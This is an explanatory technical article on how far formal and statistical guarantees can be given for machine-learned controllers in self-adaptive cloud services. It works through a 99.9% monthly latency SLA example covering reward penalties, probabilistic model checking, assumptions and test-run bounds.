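# Formal guarantees for machine-learned controllers in self-adaptive software

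## Self-adaptive software, learned controllers and service-level agreements

Self-adaptive software changes its own configuration while it runs, to keep meeting its requirements as conditions change. A cloud service, for example, may rent more servers when traffic rises and give them back at night. Researchers introduced the idea around the start of the century to manage the growing complexity of computing systems, as Hezavehi, Weyns and colleagues recount in *Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2021). For a long time engineers wrote the rules for such changes by hand, but now a machine-learning component often makes the choice. This component may be a policy trained by trial and error, a predictor fitted to past traffic, or a program that a language model wrote. Such a component, whose behaviour comes from training or generation, is a *learned controller*.

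Learned controllers often do well in tests, but tests only describe past runs, and the operator of a service usually has to make promises about its future behavior. A *guarantee* is a proved statement that a requirement holds, given with its probability, its time span and the assumptions behind the proof. Guarantees for learned controllers are much harder to obtain than good test results.

### The feedback loop

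Most self-adaptive systems follow the two-part architecture described in *Applying Machine Learning in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Gheibi, Weyns and Quin, 2021). The *managed system* does the useful work, such as serving web pages, and the *managing system* monitors and reconfigures it. Neither part controls the surrounding environment, which includes users, networks and failing hardware.

The managing system runs a loop of four functions: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. They share a store of knowledge, hence the abbreviation MAPE-K. The monitor collects measurements and updates the knowledge. The analyser uses them to determine whether the system needs to change and, if so, evaluates the alternative configurations, called *adaptation options*, which together form the *adaptation space*. The planner picks the best option for the system's goals and works out the steps to reach it, which the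 executor then carries out. MAPE-K is a reference model, so a real system may merge functions. A learned controller often analyses and plans in one step, with no separate evaluation of options that an engineer could inspect.

Adaptation spaces grow quickly with the number of services. A service that can run on 1 to 20 servers has 20 options, so an application made of ten such services has 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion. The loop may have only minutes or seconds to choose one.

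### A web service with 43.2 minutes to spare

The running example is a web service that runs on 1 to 20 identical servers. Its controller chooses the number of servers every five minutes, and a new server takes two minutes to start. The operator wants 99% of requests answered within 200 milliseconds, and counts a minute as compliant if its requests meet that target. The operator has promised customers that at least 99.9% of the minutes in each 30-day month will be compliant. Such a month has 43,200 minutes, so the promise allows 43.2 minutes of violation, the same figure that Google's *Availability Table* gives for monthly downtime at 99.9%.

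The latency target is a service-level objective (SLO) and the promise to customers is a service-level agreement (SLA). *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter from Google's book on running large services, defines an SLO as a target value for something measurable and an SLA as a contract that attaches consequences to missing the target. Most people who speak of an "SLA violation" mean a missed SLO. Google also advises against promising to meet an SLO 100% of the time, which it considers unrealistic and expensive, and recommends an *error budget*, a permitted rate of misses. The running example has an error budget of 43.2 minutes a month.

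Real agreements are similar but have more conditions. In its *Compute Engine Service Level Agreement (SLA)*, Google Cloud promises 99.9% monthly uptime for most single virtual machines, not counting interruptions shorter than a minute or errors caused by factors outside its reasonable control. Below 99.9%, the customer can claim back 10% of the month's bill for the machine, below 95% a quarter, and below 90% all of it. This credit is the sole remedy. Agreements about latency are stricter in effect. 21Vianet's *SLA for Azure Cosmos DB* (2019), which covers a Microsoft database service in China, counts an hour as bad if the slowest 1% of small reads or writes took 10 milliseconds or more. 21Vianet owes a 10% credit if fewer than 99.99% of the month's hours are good. A 30-day month has 720 hours, so one bad hour (99.86%) triggers the credit, and eight bad hours raise it to 25%. Such contracts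 also use the word "guarantee", but they mean an undertaking to pay and do not require anyone to prove that the service will meet its targets.

Suppose traffic doubles just after the controller has made its choice. The next decision may be five minutes away, and new servers need two more minutes before they can answer requests, so the service may violate its objective for seven minutes. Six such violations use 42 minutes of the month's budget, and a seventh breaks the agreement, even though the controller makes 8,640 decisions that month. *BACC* (2026), an autoscaler (a controller that sets the number of servers), addresses nearly the same problem. It measures violations every minute, chooses the number of copies of a service at fixed intervals, waits out their start-up delay, and adjusts how much risk it takes to the budget that remains.

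### Where learning enters

A learner can sit in four places in this loop.

**Forecasting load.** Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells load forecasting as a product. Its *Predictive scaling for Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling* describes a service that finds daily and weekly patterns in past load and adds capacity ahead of demand. Every day, the service's machine-learning model forecasts the capacity needed in each of the next 48 hours. In the running example, a good forecast of the nine o'clock rush would avoid the seven-minute gap because the servers could start beforehand. An ordinary rule can then turn the forecast into an action. If one server handles 100 requests a second and the forecast is 1,150, the rule sets the number of servers to 12. If 1,350 requests a second arrive, the service is two servers short.

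Analysing an option rigorously takes time, and analysing ten trillion would take too long. Gheibi and colleagues give the example of a sensor network that must keep packet loss and latency under set thresholds. A classifier predicts which options will comply, and the analyser checks only those. The classifier may discard the best option, or the only compliant one, before the analyser can check it.

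**Choosing the action.** A reinforcement-learning policy, explained below, sets the number of servers straight from what the monitor observes. Its mistakes therefore change the system directly, whereas a forecasting error affects the system only through the rule that uses the forecast.

**Writing the controller.** Ding and Wang (2026), in *HELIOS*, have a language model write short Python programs that place services on cloud machines. A simulator scores the programs, and only the best-scoring one, about 40 lines long, runs in production. They don't use the language model itself in production because of cost. Re-examining 200 services every five minutes would require 57,600 decisions a day, for an estimated $500 to $1,000 in model fees, while the machines cost $240 to $520. Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026), in *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*,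 have a language model write ordered lists of if-then rules instead. *Genetic Programming for Self-Adaptive Auto-Scaling of Microservices* (2026) evolves scaling policies rather than having a language model write them. It does this while the service runs, to restore objectives such as answering 90% of requests within 500 milliseconds.

Code written offline has a large advantage for guarantees because it is fixed and readable before it goes live, so engineers can analyse the code that will run. A policy that keeps learning may have changed since they last analysed it.

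### States, actions and rewards

Both reinforcement learning and much of the work on guarantees start from the *Markov decision process* (MDP). In the definition Arya and colleagues use, an MDP has a finite set of states S, an initial state s₀, a finite set of actions A, and a function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. For the web service, a state could combine the number of running servers with the load. Suppose load is either low, requiring four servers, or high, requiring eight. In the state "four servers, low load", the action "keep four" might lead back to the same state with probability 0.95 and to "four servers, high load", where requests are late, with probability 0.05. The action "go to eight" costs more but is safe at either load once the new servers are running.

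The model assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Real traffic also depends on earlier states, so engineers add information such as the time of day to the state.

A *policy* assigns an action to each state. Fixing the policy removes all choice from the model and leaves only chance, so anyone who knows the probabilities P can calculate how often the service will end up in a bad state. A reinforcement-learning algorithm can search for a policy without knowing P. After each action it receives a number, the *reward*, and it looks for a policy with a high expected *return*, the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

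Q-learning is the textbook method. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards, and corrects the estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the estimate is −20, the reward is −8, the best estimate in the next state is −10, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The reward plus the discounted next estimate is −8 − 9 = −17, so the current estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to −19.7. Larger systems replace the table of estimates with a neural network. Methods like this are *model-free*, meaning that they learn from observed outcomes without constructing P, so training does not produce the model that a proof would need.

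Reinforcement learning fits badly with an SLA partly because its reward combines goals that the contract keeps separate. In *Learning to Remember* (2026), which describes an autoscaler for edge computing, SLO compliance has a weight of 0.55 in the reward. Processor efficiency, request success rate and stability share the rest, and the developers tuned the weights empirically. Suppose a reward deducts 1 unit per server for each five-minute step and 100 units for each violated minute. A spare server then reduces the reward by 8,640 units a month. If removing it leads to 60 violated minutes, the penalty is only 6,000, so the policy with the best return removes the server and exceeds the SLA's limit by almost 17 minutes. At a penalty of 150 per minute, it would keep the server. Both policies maximise their reward, so whether the SLA is met depends on the chosen weight. *Safe* reinforcement learning,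 the subject of a chapter in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), adds hard constraints and cost budgets for this reason.

The other is *exploration*. A learner that never tries six servers at noon cannot learn whether six are enough, so it has to take some actions whose results it cannot yet predict. A controller that chooses at random in 1% of its decisions does so about 86 times a month. If one in ten of those choices leaves the service short for the full five minutes, exploration alone uses up all 43.2 minutes. Developers can avoid this by training the controller in a simulator, but its performance then depends on how closely the simulator resembles the real service.

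### Guarantees before learned controllers

Self-adaptive systems had guarantees before they had learners, and one source of them was control theory, the mathematics behind thermostats and autopilots. An engineer picks a *set point* for a measured quantity, and the controller acts on the error, the gap between measurement and set point. Diniz Caldas, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *A Hybrid Approach Combining Control Theory and AI for Engineering Self-Adaptive Systems*, use the common proportional-integral controller:

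u(t) = K_p e(t) + K_i Σ e(j)

Here u(t) is the control action, e(t) is the current error, and the sum runs over the errors in a recent window. The engineer tunes the constants K_p and K_i. Suppose the web service has a target latency of 150 milliseconds, the error is the measured latency minus the target, K_p = 0.02 and K_i = 0.01. After errors of 10, 30 and 40 milliseconds, the controller's output is 0.02 × 40 + 0.01 × 80 = 1.6 servers above the baseline, or two in practice.

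Given a mathematical model of how latency responds to the number of servers, an engineer can prove properties of this loop. The loop is *stable* if latency settles near some value after a disturbance. The *settling time* is how long that takes, the *overshoot* is how far latency goes past the set point on the way, and the *steady-state error* is the distance from the set point that remains. The engineer can also prove that the loop is robust, meaning that it still converges when measurements are noisy or the model is somewhat inaccurate. These guarantees hold only under stated assumptions about operating conditions, which a service that has already reached its twentieth server no longer satisfies. Proving convergence also doesn't prove that the service meets its SLA, because calculating a monthly total from a settling time of seven minutes requires a bound on the number of disturbances in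 a month.

Control theory and learning can be combined in one system. Diniz Caldas and colleagues used regression and an evolutionary search to tune the constants of their controller, and measured overshoot and steady-state error below 3% on a prototype that monitors patients' vital signs. These results are experimental, although controllers of this type are known for their proofs. The other established source of guarantees was run-time model checking, in which the managing system computes the probability that an option meets the requirements before adopting it.

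### How researchers saw the gap

Gheibi and colleagues searched the literature on machine learning in MAPE-based systems, found 6,709 papers and kept 109. In 36 of these the learner updated adaptation rules or policies, in 23 it predicted or analysed resource use, and in 16 it reduced a large adaptation space. Model-free reinforcement learning was the most popular method, with 29 papers. Only 21 papers discussed open challenges, and just one of them named guarantees on the results of learning. Another paper reported that its method optimised the system without satisfying all SLAs. The low count is weak evidence about how much the problem mattered, since, as the reviewers point out, most of the reported challenges also apply to papers that never mention them. In their conclusion, the reviewers themselves list determining the bounds that learning places on guarantees for a system's goals as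 a research opportunity.

In a survey by Hezavehi and colleagues, 44 of the 51 researchers who responded (86%) chose "providing assurances" as a reason why uncertainty is hard to handle in safety-critical self-adaptive systems, and more than half also chose the integration of machine learning. Only one respondent wrote, in a free-text answer, that the real challenge with machine learning is to provide formal guarantees, though Hezavehi and colleagues make a similar point in their discussion. Yet 36 of the 51 thought that self-adaptive systems can cope with at least some unanticipated changes, and the approach they named most often was learning.

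*LLMs in Cloud* (2026) reports on a more recent review by Machiraju and colleagues, which covered 60 studies of machine-learning autoscalers from 2015 to 2025. The review identified slow actuation and stale measurements as the main unresolved bottlenecks, and these delays cause the seven-minute gap. Papers on new autoscalers still tend to support their claims with measurements. *SLO-Scaler* (2026) cut the rate of SLO violations under bursty traffic to 6.7%, from 15.3% with the standard autoscaler of Kubernetes, a widely used system for running cloud software. Under regular, periodic traffic, the rate was 2.1%. In a month, 2.1% of the minutes would be 907, and the running example allows only 43.2.

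Researchers have begun to prove properties of controllers written by language models. Ding and Wang prove limits on what any generated program can do to the system, but their figures for SLO violations come from simulation. In October 2026, Arya and colleagues wrote that earlier probabilistic model checking of language-model output had been limited to preliminary single-case studies. They check each rule list against a model of the environment where it is about to run. About 90% of the checks succeeded on simulated grid maps that the language model had not seen.

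## What a guarantee states: the requirement, the probability and the assumptions

A proof about a learned controller establishes one precise sentence. People who quote the result often drop half of it, which makes it sound stronger than it is. In full, a guarantee has this form:

*Under assumptions A, with confidence 1 − δ over the data, the policy meets requirement φ with probability at least θ over time span T.*

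For the web service, φ could be "at most 43.2 minutes of violation" and T a 30-day month. The assumptions A might be that 20 servers can always handle the demand and that a new server always starts within two minutes. With θ = 0.99, the service may break the agreement in one month out of a hundred even if all the assumptions hold.

The confidence 1 − δ concerns the data. The operator has to estimate how traffic behaves from a limited sample, such as last year's logs, and a sample can mislead by chance. If δ = 0.05, the method behind the guarantee produces a false one for at most 5% of the samples that the operator could have drawn. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, recommend reporting the two probabilities separately, in a nested formula. With θ for the inner probability, it reads:

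Pr_D[ Pr_Ω[φ] ≥ θ ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the random collection of data before deployment, and Ω is the random course of events afterwards. More data can make δ smaller, but it doesn't change how often a given policy fails.

Some guarantees have no δ because they take the model as given. Arya and colleagues test their rule lists on a simulated robot that must visit three goals on a grid. In the model, 70% of moves go as intended, and the rest slip to one side or the other equally often. The robot must reach each goal with probability at least 0.8, written P≥0.8[F at_k], where F means "eventually". It must also reach the goals in order. The rules may leave several moves open, so the model checker computes the probability for the least favourable choices. In one example, the worst-case probability of reaching the second goal before the third is 0.793, and the system rejects the rule list. The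 90% success rate from the previous section is instead the share of new maps on which a rule list passed, and on each of those maps the required probabilities hold.

The same robot must avoid a moving obstacle with probability at least 0.7 on each of the three legs of its trip. Each leg may fail with probability up to 0.3, and the three failure probabilities can add up to 0.9, so the bounds for each leg alone guarantee only a 0.1 chance of avoiding the obstacle on the whole trip.

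### Five meanings of "99.9%"

An operator who promises 99.9% compliance could mean any of five things.

| Form | Meaning for the web service | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| On every run | No month has more than 43.2 violated minutes | No breach, as long as the assumptions hold |
| With a probability on each run | Each month has at least a 99% chance of staying within 43.2 minutes | One month in 100 with any number of violated minutes |
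| In expectation | The mean over all possible months is at most 43.2 minutes | 44 violated minutes in 98% of months |
| On long-run average | Over an ever longer period, the share of compliant minutes approaches at least 99.9% | A first month without a single compliant minute |
| With confidence over samples | One of the statements above holds, unless the data were misleading | A false statement, for up to 5% of possible samples |

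*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing a safety requirement for a learner. Most of them either limit an expected value or require safety "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. Requiring probability 1 usually makes the learner safer but lowers its reward. For a finite model and a finite time span, it rules out every unsafe run that has any chance of occurring.

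Engineers who use model checkers write such requirements in a formal language, commonly probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). Its operator P bounds a probability, and an extension adds an operator R for expected totals. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (2025) defines R≤r[C≤k] as true if the expected reward accumulated over k steps is at most r. The "reward" can be any quantity, including an undesirable one. If each violated minute counts as a reward of 1, the expectation form of the running example is R≤43.2[C≤43200].

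Long-run averages are common in reliability engineering. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, give the example of a network whose long-run availability is at least 98%. This requirement does not limit downtime in any particular month. A service that is down for its whole first month and never again has a long-run availability of 100%.

The phrase "with high probability" causes the most confusion, because it can refer to the runs or to the data. The safety theorem of *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees, with probability at least 1 − 2δ over the randomness of learning, that every policy the learner selects for execution keeps its *expected* total cost within the limit. A single run of such a policy may still far exceed that limit.

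### Average months and bad months

A looser target than the SLA's might allow the objective to be violated for at most 14.4 minutes a day on average, or 1% of the time. A service that works perfectly on 99% of days and is down all day on the other 1% meets this limit exactly. If the days are independent, the probability of at least one such outage in a 30-day month is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%.

Limiting the mean to the SLA's own 43.2 minutes a month doesn't solve the problem, because services with almost the same mean can break the agreement at very different rates. A service with 44 violated minutes in 98% of months and none in the rest has a mean of 43.12, so it meets the limit on the mean but breaks the agreement almost every month. A service that is down all day on one day in a thousand has a mean of 43.2 but breaks the agreement in only 3% of months.

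A mean does limit the probability of a bad month. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative quantity reaches a value b is at most its mean divided by b. A breach takes 44 whole minutes, so to show from the mean alone that its probability is below 1%, the operator would have to prove a mean below 0.44 minutes, or about 26 seconds a month. This is a hundred times stricter than the agreement seems to require.

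In *Robust Probabilistic Model Checking with Continuous Reward Domains*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) criticise the use of means in self-adaptive systems for this reason. Their example is a drone whose energy use per flight has a mean of 7.51 and a standard deviation of 4.91. The values form two separate clusters, so few flights use about 7.51. From the mean and standard deviation, a standard inequality guarantees only that at least half of all flights use less than 12.42. Ji and colleagues therefore approximate the whole distribution and check *chance requirements* of the form Pr(R ≤ r*) ≥ α. With R as the month's violated minutes, r* = 43.2 and α = 0.99, this is the requirement the web service needs.

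Reinforcement learning has the same problem. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) train policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone, and want to limit the probability of a collision during a whole flight. They point out that limiting the expected total cost is not equivalent to limiting this probability, although a strict enough limit on the cost also limits the probability. This is because, by Boole's inequality, the probability of at least one violation is never greater than the expected number of violations. Wachi and colleagues use the inequality for the same purpose. If the expected number of minutes with a violation is at most 0.01 a day, the chance of any violation that day is at most 1%.

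A service can satisfy the probability requirement without meeting the strict limit on the mean. The service that is down all day on 1% of days has only a 1% chance of any violation on a given day, but its expected number of violated minutes is 14.4. This is 1,440 times the strict limit, so an operator who used that limit would reject the service. Many well-known algorithms of constrained reinforcement learning, which trains a policy under explicit limits, still use expected cost. Costs then add up as rewards do, so existing methods for estimating returns also work for the constraint.

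### From one decision to a month

Many methods certify one decision at a time. The web service's controller makes 288 decisions a day. If each is certified to succeed with probability 99%, and they succeed or fail independently, the probability that all of them succeed is 0.99²⁸⁸, or about 5.5%.

Boole's inequality also gives a way to fix this without assuming independence. To keep the probability of any failure in a day below 1%, it is enough to divide the 1% among the 288 decisions, which limits each decision's failure probability to 0.0000347. For a month of 8,640 decisions, the limit is about 0.00000116, or roughly one in 860,000, a rate that hardly any operator could confirm by testing.

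The SLA is less strict because it allows some failures. If each failed decision counts as a full five minutes of failure, eight failures total 40 minutes and the ninth breaks the agreement. If decisions fail independently with probability 0.0004 each, the chance of nine or more failures in a month is just below 1%. That failure rate is 350 times the rate allowed if the month must have no failures. Proving that the actual requirement is met can therefore be much easier than proving that nothing ever goes wrong.

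The calculation assumes independence, but real violations tend to come in groups. The experiments in *Learning to Remember* include KEDA, a widely used autoscaler for Kubernetes that follows fixed rules. On one of the two test clusters, the slowest tenth of requests took more than 50 milliseconds in 5.6% of the one-minute intervals. KEDA had a streak of 24 such intervals, which would practically never occur if the intervals were independent. Two such streaks would use up the web service's monthly budget.

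A controller can keep track of the remaining budget instead of certifying every decision to the same standard. Wachi and colleagues restate the known result that a total stays within its limit exactly when each step adds no more than what remains of the budget. After six violations of seven minutes each, the web service has 1.2 minutes left, so no later five-minute interval may contain more than one violated minute. If the state includes the remaining budget, the policy can become more cautious as the budget shrinks.

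The probability of a guarantee can also fall as it covers more updates. Mestres and colleagues prove a bound that holds over K successive policy updates with probability at least 1 − Kδ̄, where δ̄ is the failure probability allowed for one update. With 1,000 updates, the guaranteed probability is zero if δ̄ = 0.001 and 99% if δ̄ = 0.00001. The number of trial runs needed for each update grows with the logarithm of 1/δ̄, so the smaller value requires at most about 56% more runs.

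### Actions and outcomes

"Never order a reduction below two servers" is an *action constraint*. A few lines of code between the controller and the system can check every order and block the ones that break the rule. The rule then holds for any policy, even an untrained one, and for any traffic. "Answer 99% of requests within 200 milliseconds" is an *outcome constraint*, because the result depends on users, networks and hardware as well as the controller.

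No controller can enforce an outcome constraint in every environment. Suppose a system has only 20 servers, and each handles 100 requests a second, for a total of 2,000. If 2,500 requests arrive every second, the queue grows by 500 a second. After one minute, 30,000 requests are waiting, and a new one has to wait 15 seconds. No policy can prevent this with 20 servers, so any guarantee about latency needs an assumption about demand.

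The controller could turn away a fifth of the requests and answer the others on time. This would meet the requirement only if the contract doesn't count rejected requests as missed. In that case, the operator could keep the latency promise by answering fewer requests, and customers would need a separate promise about rejections.

Requirements on outcomes are easy to mistake for rules about actions. "At least two servers are running" describes an outcome, because a machine can crash without any order from the controller. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) draws a related distinction between explicit constraints, which have a formula that a program can evaluate, and implicit constraints, for which a learner must first estimate whether an action is acceptable. An action constraint is usually explicit. To judge an action by its later effect on latency, a system needs a model or a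 trained predictor, and any guarantee then depends on the accuracy of that model or predictor. The same is true of shields, which replace or remove actions that they cannot certify, when they protect an outcome.

The autoscaler in *Learning to Remember* has both kinds of constraint. Its software clips every action to the permitted settings, so an invalid setting cannot reach the cluster. Its developers, Shaikh, Reali and Femminella, have only measurements for latency, and they describe some violations as unavoidable while new copies of a service start up. They also capped the number of copies at 100 to suit the heaviest load in their tests, 2,587 requests a minute, so their compliance figures apply to a system with enough capacity for its peak load.

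### Why a penalty is only a preference

Developers of learned autoscalers usually put the SLO into the reward. *Learning to Remember* concerns serverless computing, in which a platform runs copies of small functions on demand. Its reward for each one-minute step is

R = 0.55 R_SLO + 0.25 R_CPU + 0.12 R_success + 0.08 R_stability

R_SLO is 1 if the average latency is at most 20 milliseconds, falls to 0.5 at 50 milliseconds and becomes negative above that, but never drops below −1. A minute with the worst latency therefore scores 0.55 × 2 = 1.1 less than one with perfect latency, whether requests take one second or ten. R_CPU ranges from almost 0 to 1, so moving from very poor to perfect processor efficiency adds almost 0.25 a minute, and five minutes of that gain outweigh one minute of the worst latency. The formula sets no maximum number of violations.

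KEDA kept average latency within 50 milliseconds in 100% of steps and received a reward of 0.635 on one cluster and 0.620 on the other. The learned controller complied in 98.8% of steps and received 0.732. It scored higher largely because it ran about 12 copies on average, compared with KEDA's 47. If the web service missed its target in 1.2% of minutes, the violations would total 518 minutes a month, twelve times the SLA's limit. KEDA's figures come from a single run on each cluster. Shaikh and colleagues changed each reward weight by 50% in both directions, alone and in combination, and the learned controller always ranked first. However, they rescored finished runs rather than retraining with the new weights, which could have produced a different policy.

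Which controller complies better also depends on the exact wording of φ. When Shaikh and colleagues repeated the count using 90th-percentile latency instead of average latency, KEDA's compliance fell to 95.1% and 94.4% on the two clusters, and the learned controller's was 97.6% and 94.3%. A guarantee about average latency would have allowed all of these KEDA violations.

A larger penalty for violations may not help. Suppose three policies for the web service use 4, 8 and 9 servers on average and cause 100, 40 and 0 violated minutes a month. Of the policies that meet the SLA, the 8-server policy uses the fewest servers. The learner minimises the number of servers plus c times the violated minutes. The 8-server policy has a lower total than the 4-server policy only if c is above 0.067, and a lower total than the 9-server policy only if c is below 0.025. No value of c satisfies both conditions,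 so the learner always chooses a policy that either violates the SLA or uses more servers than necessary.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove in *Position* that this can also happen in continuous problems. They minimise cos x between 0 and π/2 while requiring sin x ≤ ε, for a limit ε between 0 and 1. The correct answer is the point where sin x equals ε. With a fixed penalty, the minimum always lies at one end of the interval, so the penalised solution either breaks the limit or stays needlessly far below it. Where a suitable weight does exist, finding it can take many attempts. In one of their examples, which required removing at least half of a neural network's parameters, the search took seven full training runs.

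They also object that penalty weights make it harder to hold anyone accountable for relaxing a requirement. If the requirement is "at most 43.2 minutes", raising it to 60 is a visible change that a customer could dispute. Lowering a penalty weight from 150 to 100 can have the same effect but looks like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues recommend writing the limit into the training problem as a constraint. They acknowledge that a constraint satisfied on the training data may not hold on new data, so the operator still does not have a guarantee.

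### When an SLA is a price

Penalties are the right model for some requirements. Under the Google Cloud agreement described earlier, the customer's only remedy is a credit on the bill, so an operator bound by such a contract can treat a breach as a financial cost. Suppose the web service earns $10,000 a month, a breach triggers a 10% credit of $1,000, and a spare server costs $100. The server is worth renting if it lowers the probability of a breach from 15% to 3%, which saves $120 in expected credits, but not if it lowers the probability only to 7%, which saves $80.

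Even then, the penalty has to follow the contract. With Google's thresholds, the 44th violated minute of the month would cost the operator $1,000, and the next 2,116 would cost nothing, because the credit rises again only when uptime falls below 95%. A reward that deducts a fixed amount per minute does not reflect this jump. A reward that copies the contract exactly is worse, because once the service has broken the agreement, a policy that maximises the reward may run as few servers as possible for the rest of the month. Few operators would want this, since customers may leave after such a month, and the contract does not quantify that loss.

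An SLA is a hard requirement when a law or standard fixes the limit, or when no payment can make up for a failure, as with a service that dispatches ambulances. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention *safety integrity levels*, which set acceptable probabilities or rates of failure. Technical standards for safety-critical systems build on these levels, and some of the standards are mandatory. "Hard" means that the operator may not violate the limit to reduce costs. A hard requirement can still permit some failures, so θ can be less than 1.

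### From the model to the running service

The remaining part of the template is A, the assumptions. Li and colleagues examined how researchers state assumptions about cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment such as cars and robots. They collected 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and run-time assurance, and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees.

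Their framework has four elements: a model m, the offline data and other material x used to design it, the real system w, and the environment e in which it operates. An *abstract guarantee* Ĝ is a property of m and x, and a theorem or a model checker can establish it without any reference to a particular machine. An *operational guarantee* G is a property of w and e. An assumption A connects them:

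if (m, x) satisfies Ĝ, and (w, e, m, x) satisfies A, then (w, e) satisfies G

For the web service, m is the Markov decision process, x is last year's traffic log, w is the actual cluster, and e includes next month's users. A model checker could prove that the policy stays within 43.2 minutes with probability 0.99 in m. To apply this result to next month, the operator must also assume that users will behave as they did last year. Li and colleagues use the same kind of assumption, that there is no distribution shift, as an example involving all four elements. If the assumption fails, the service may still meet its SLA, but the proof is no longer a reason to expect that.

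The survey found that 53.8% of the labels given to assumptions concerned modelling, such as how researchers simplified the system and how closely the model matched it. Only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. Explicit assumptions about neural networks were rare, even though many of the systems contained such networks. Many safety guarantees also held only for certain starting states. For example, a guarantee for the web service might hold only if eight servers are running at the start of the month.

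These counts are limited because Li and colleagues assigned the labels by hand, and a second person checked only a sample of 10 to 20%. They also left out real-time scheduling and security, and they note that authors may have omitted assumptions to save space. Still, a missing assumption about sensing would matter a great deal for an autoscaler. If the monitor reports latency two minutes late, the policy acts on old data, and a proof that assumes current measurements does not apply.

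Two guarantees with the same θ can differ greatly in value because of their assumptions. A proof that holds for any demand up to 2,000 requests a second is more useful than one that holds only up to 1,000. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) describes robustness as achieving the strongest guarantees under the weakest assumptions about the environment. Its controllers, which a program derives automatically from a formal specification, also depend on the environment behaving as the specification assumes.

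An assumption can also fail inside the controller. Mestres and colleagues report that the version of their algorithm they ran on the humanoid and the drone did not meet all the conditions of their theorems. The proved bounds therefore do not apply to that version, and the robots' successful runs are experimental evidence about it.

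## What test runs can establish about a learned controller

Successful runs can support a guarantee, though a weaker one than people usually draw from them. Suppose the operator of the web service has simulated 1,000 months with a new learned controller, and no month had more than 43.2 violated minutes. The operator argues as follows:

1. The runs were independent of one another.
2. They took place under the conditions that the service will meet in use.
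3. The controller that goes live is the one that ran in the tests.
4. The tests measured what the agreement requires.
5. So the service will meet its SLA.

Even if all four premises are true, they support only an upper limit on the failure rate, not the conclusion. A controller that breaks the agreement in one month out of 1,000 on average has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 months without a breach.

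### What a clean record proves

Let p be the probability that a run fails. Then n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The operator picks a level, usually 5%, and rules out every p for which a clean record would have been less likely than that. The largest p that remains solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a controller completes 1,000 month-long test runs without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.3% per run, at 95% confidence. For a large number n of failure-free runs, the limit is roughly 3/n. Showing at the same confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 failure-free runs.

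Testing for 2,995 months in real time would take almost 250 years. Even the looser requirement from the previous section, a 99% chance of compliance each month, would take 299 clean months, or 25 years. The operator therefore needs either a simulator or shorter runs. If each five-minute decision counts as a run, 2,995 runs take ten and a half days, but they then limit the failure rate per decision, not per month. If 0.1% of decisions fail and each failure causes a five-minute violation, violations average 43.2 minutes a month, and about half of all months break the agreement even if the failures are independent. Keeping the chance of a breach in a given month below 1% requires a failure rate of 0.0004 per decision, which would take 7,488 clean decisions to establish.

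Good controllers can also often fail the test. One that fails in 1 run out of 2,000 on average has half the failure rate that the 0.1% limit allows, yet it has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 runs. The Clopper–Pearson bound extends the formula to records with failures, and it still certifies the 0.1% limit after one failure in 4,742 runs. The operator has to fix the number of runs beforehand, because testing until the figures look good no longer gives 95% confidence.

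### Objections to the four premises

Runs that share their traffic are not independent. *BACC* simulated its autoscaler on five traces of real traffic, with two kinds of SLO, two compliance targets and ten random seeds. The autoscaler met the target in all 200 combinations, which would limit the failure rate to 1.5% if the runs were independent. However, the seeds changed only how the simulated service responded, and the traffic always came from the same five traces. If only the five traces count as independent runs, the limit rises to 45%. Even this limit does not extend to other services, because *BACC* chose the traces to cover different patterns and did not draw them at random.

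Dependence between test windows can also be mild. In *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) re-evaluated three well-known reinforcement-learning systems for managing computing resources. For one of them, an autoscaler by Rossi and colleagues, they took 30 test windows from a single long run. The correlation between neighbouring windows was below 0.25, and the conclusions did not change when the analysis kept neighbouring windows together in blocks.

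The premise about conditions is harder to check, and more runs don't help. Khilji and colleagues point out that the public simulators they used leave out contention between services, very short bursts and irregular scheduling, all of which matter greatly in production. If a simulator cannot produce these events, even 2,995 runs will not test how the controller handles them. Mandrioli and Maggio describe a further difficulty for self-adaptive software in *Testing Self-Adaptive Software with Probabilistic Guarantees on Performance Metrics* (2020). Engineers add an adaptation layer so that the system can handle circumstances nobody foresaw, but testers have to define the circumstances before they can sample from them.

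A policy that keeps learning violates the third premise. Rossi's autoscaler updates its table of estimates while it runs. In Khilji and colleagues' reproduction, it had a cost of 204.1 while learning and 608.9 with the table frozen. When measurements arrived ten seconds late, the learning version's cost was 965 lower than that of a simple threshold controller, while the frozen version's was 234 higher. A test of either version is therefore poor evidence about the other.

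Choosing among tested versions causes a similar problem. If an operator tests 20 versions that each fail in 0.1% of runs, and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one version completes 2,995 runs without failing. Ding and Wang use a simulator to pick the best of many candidate language-model programs. Bounding the chosen program's failure rate would require fresh test runs or a learning-theory bound that covers all candidates at once.

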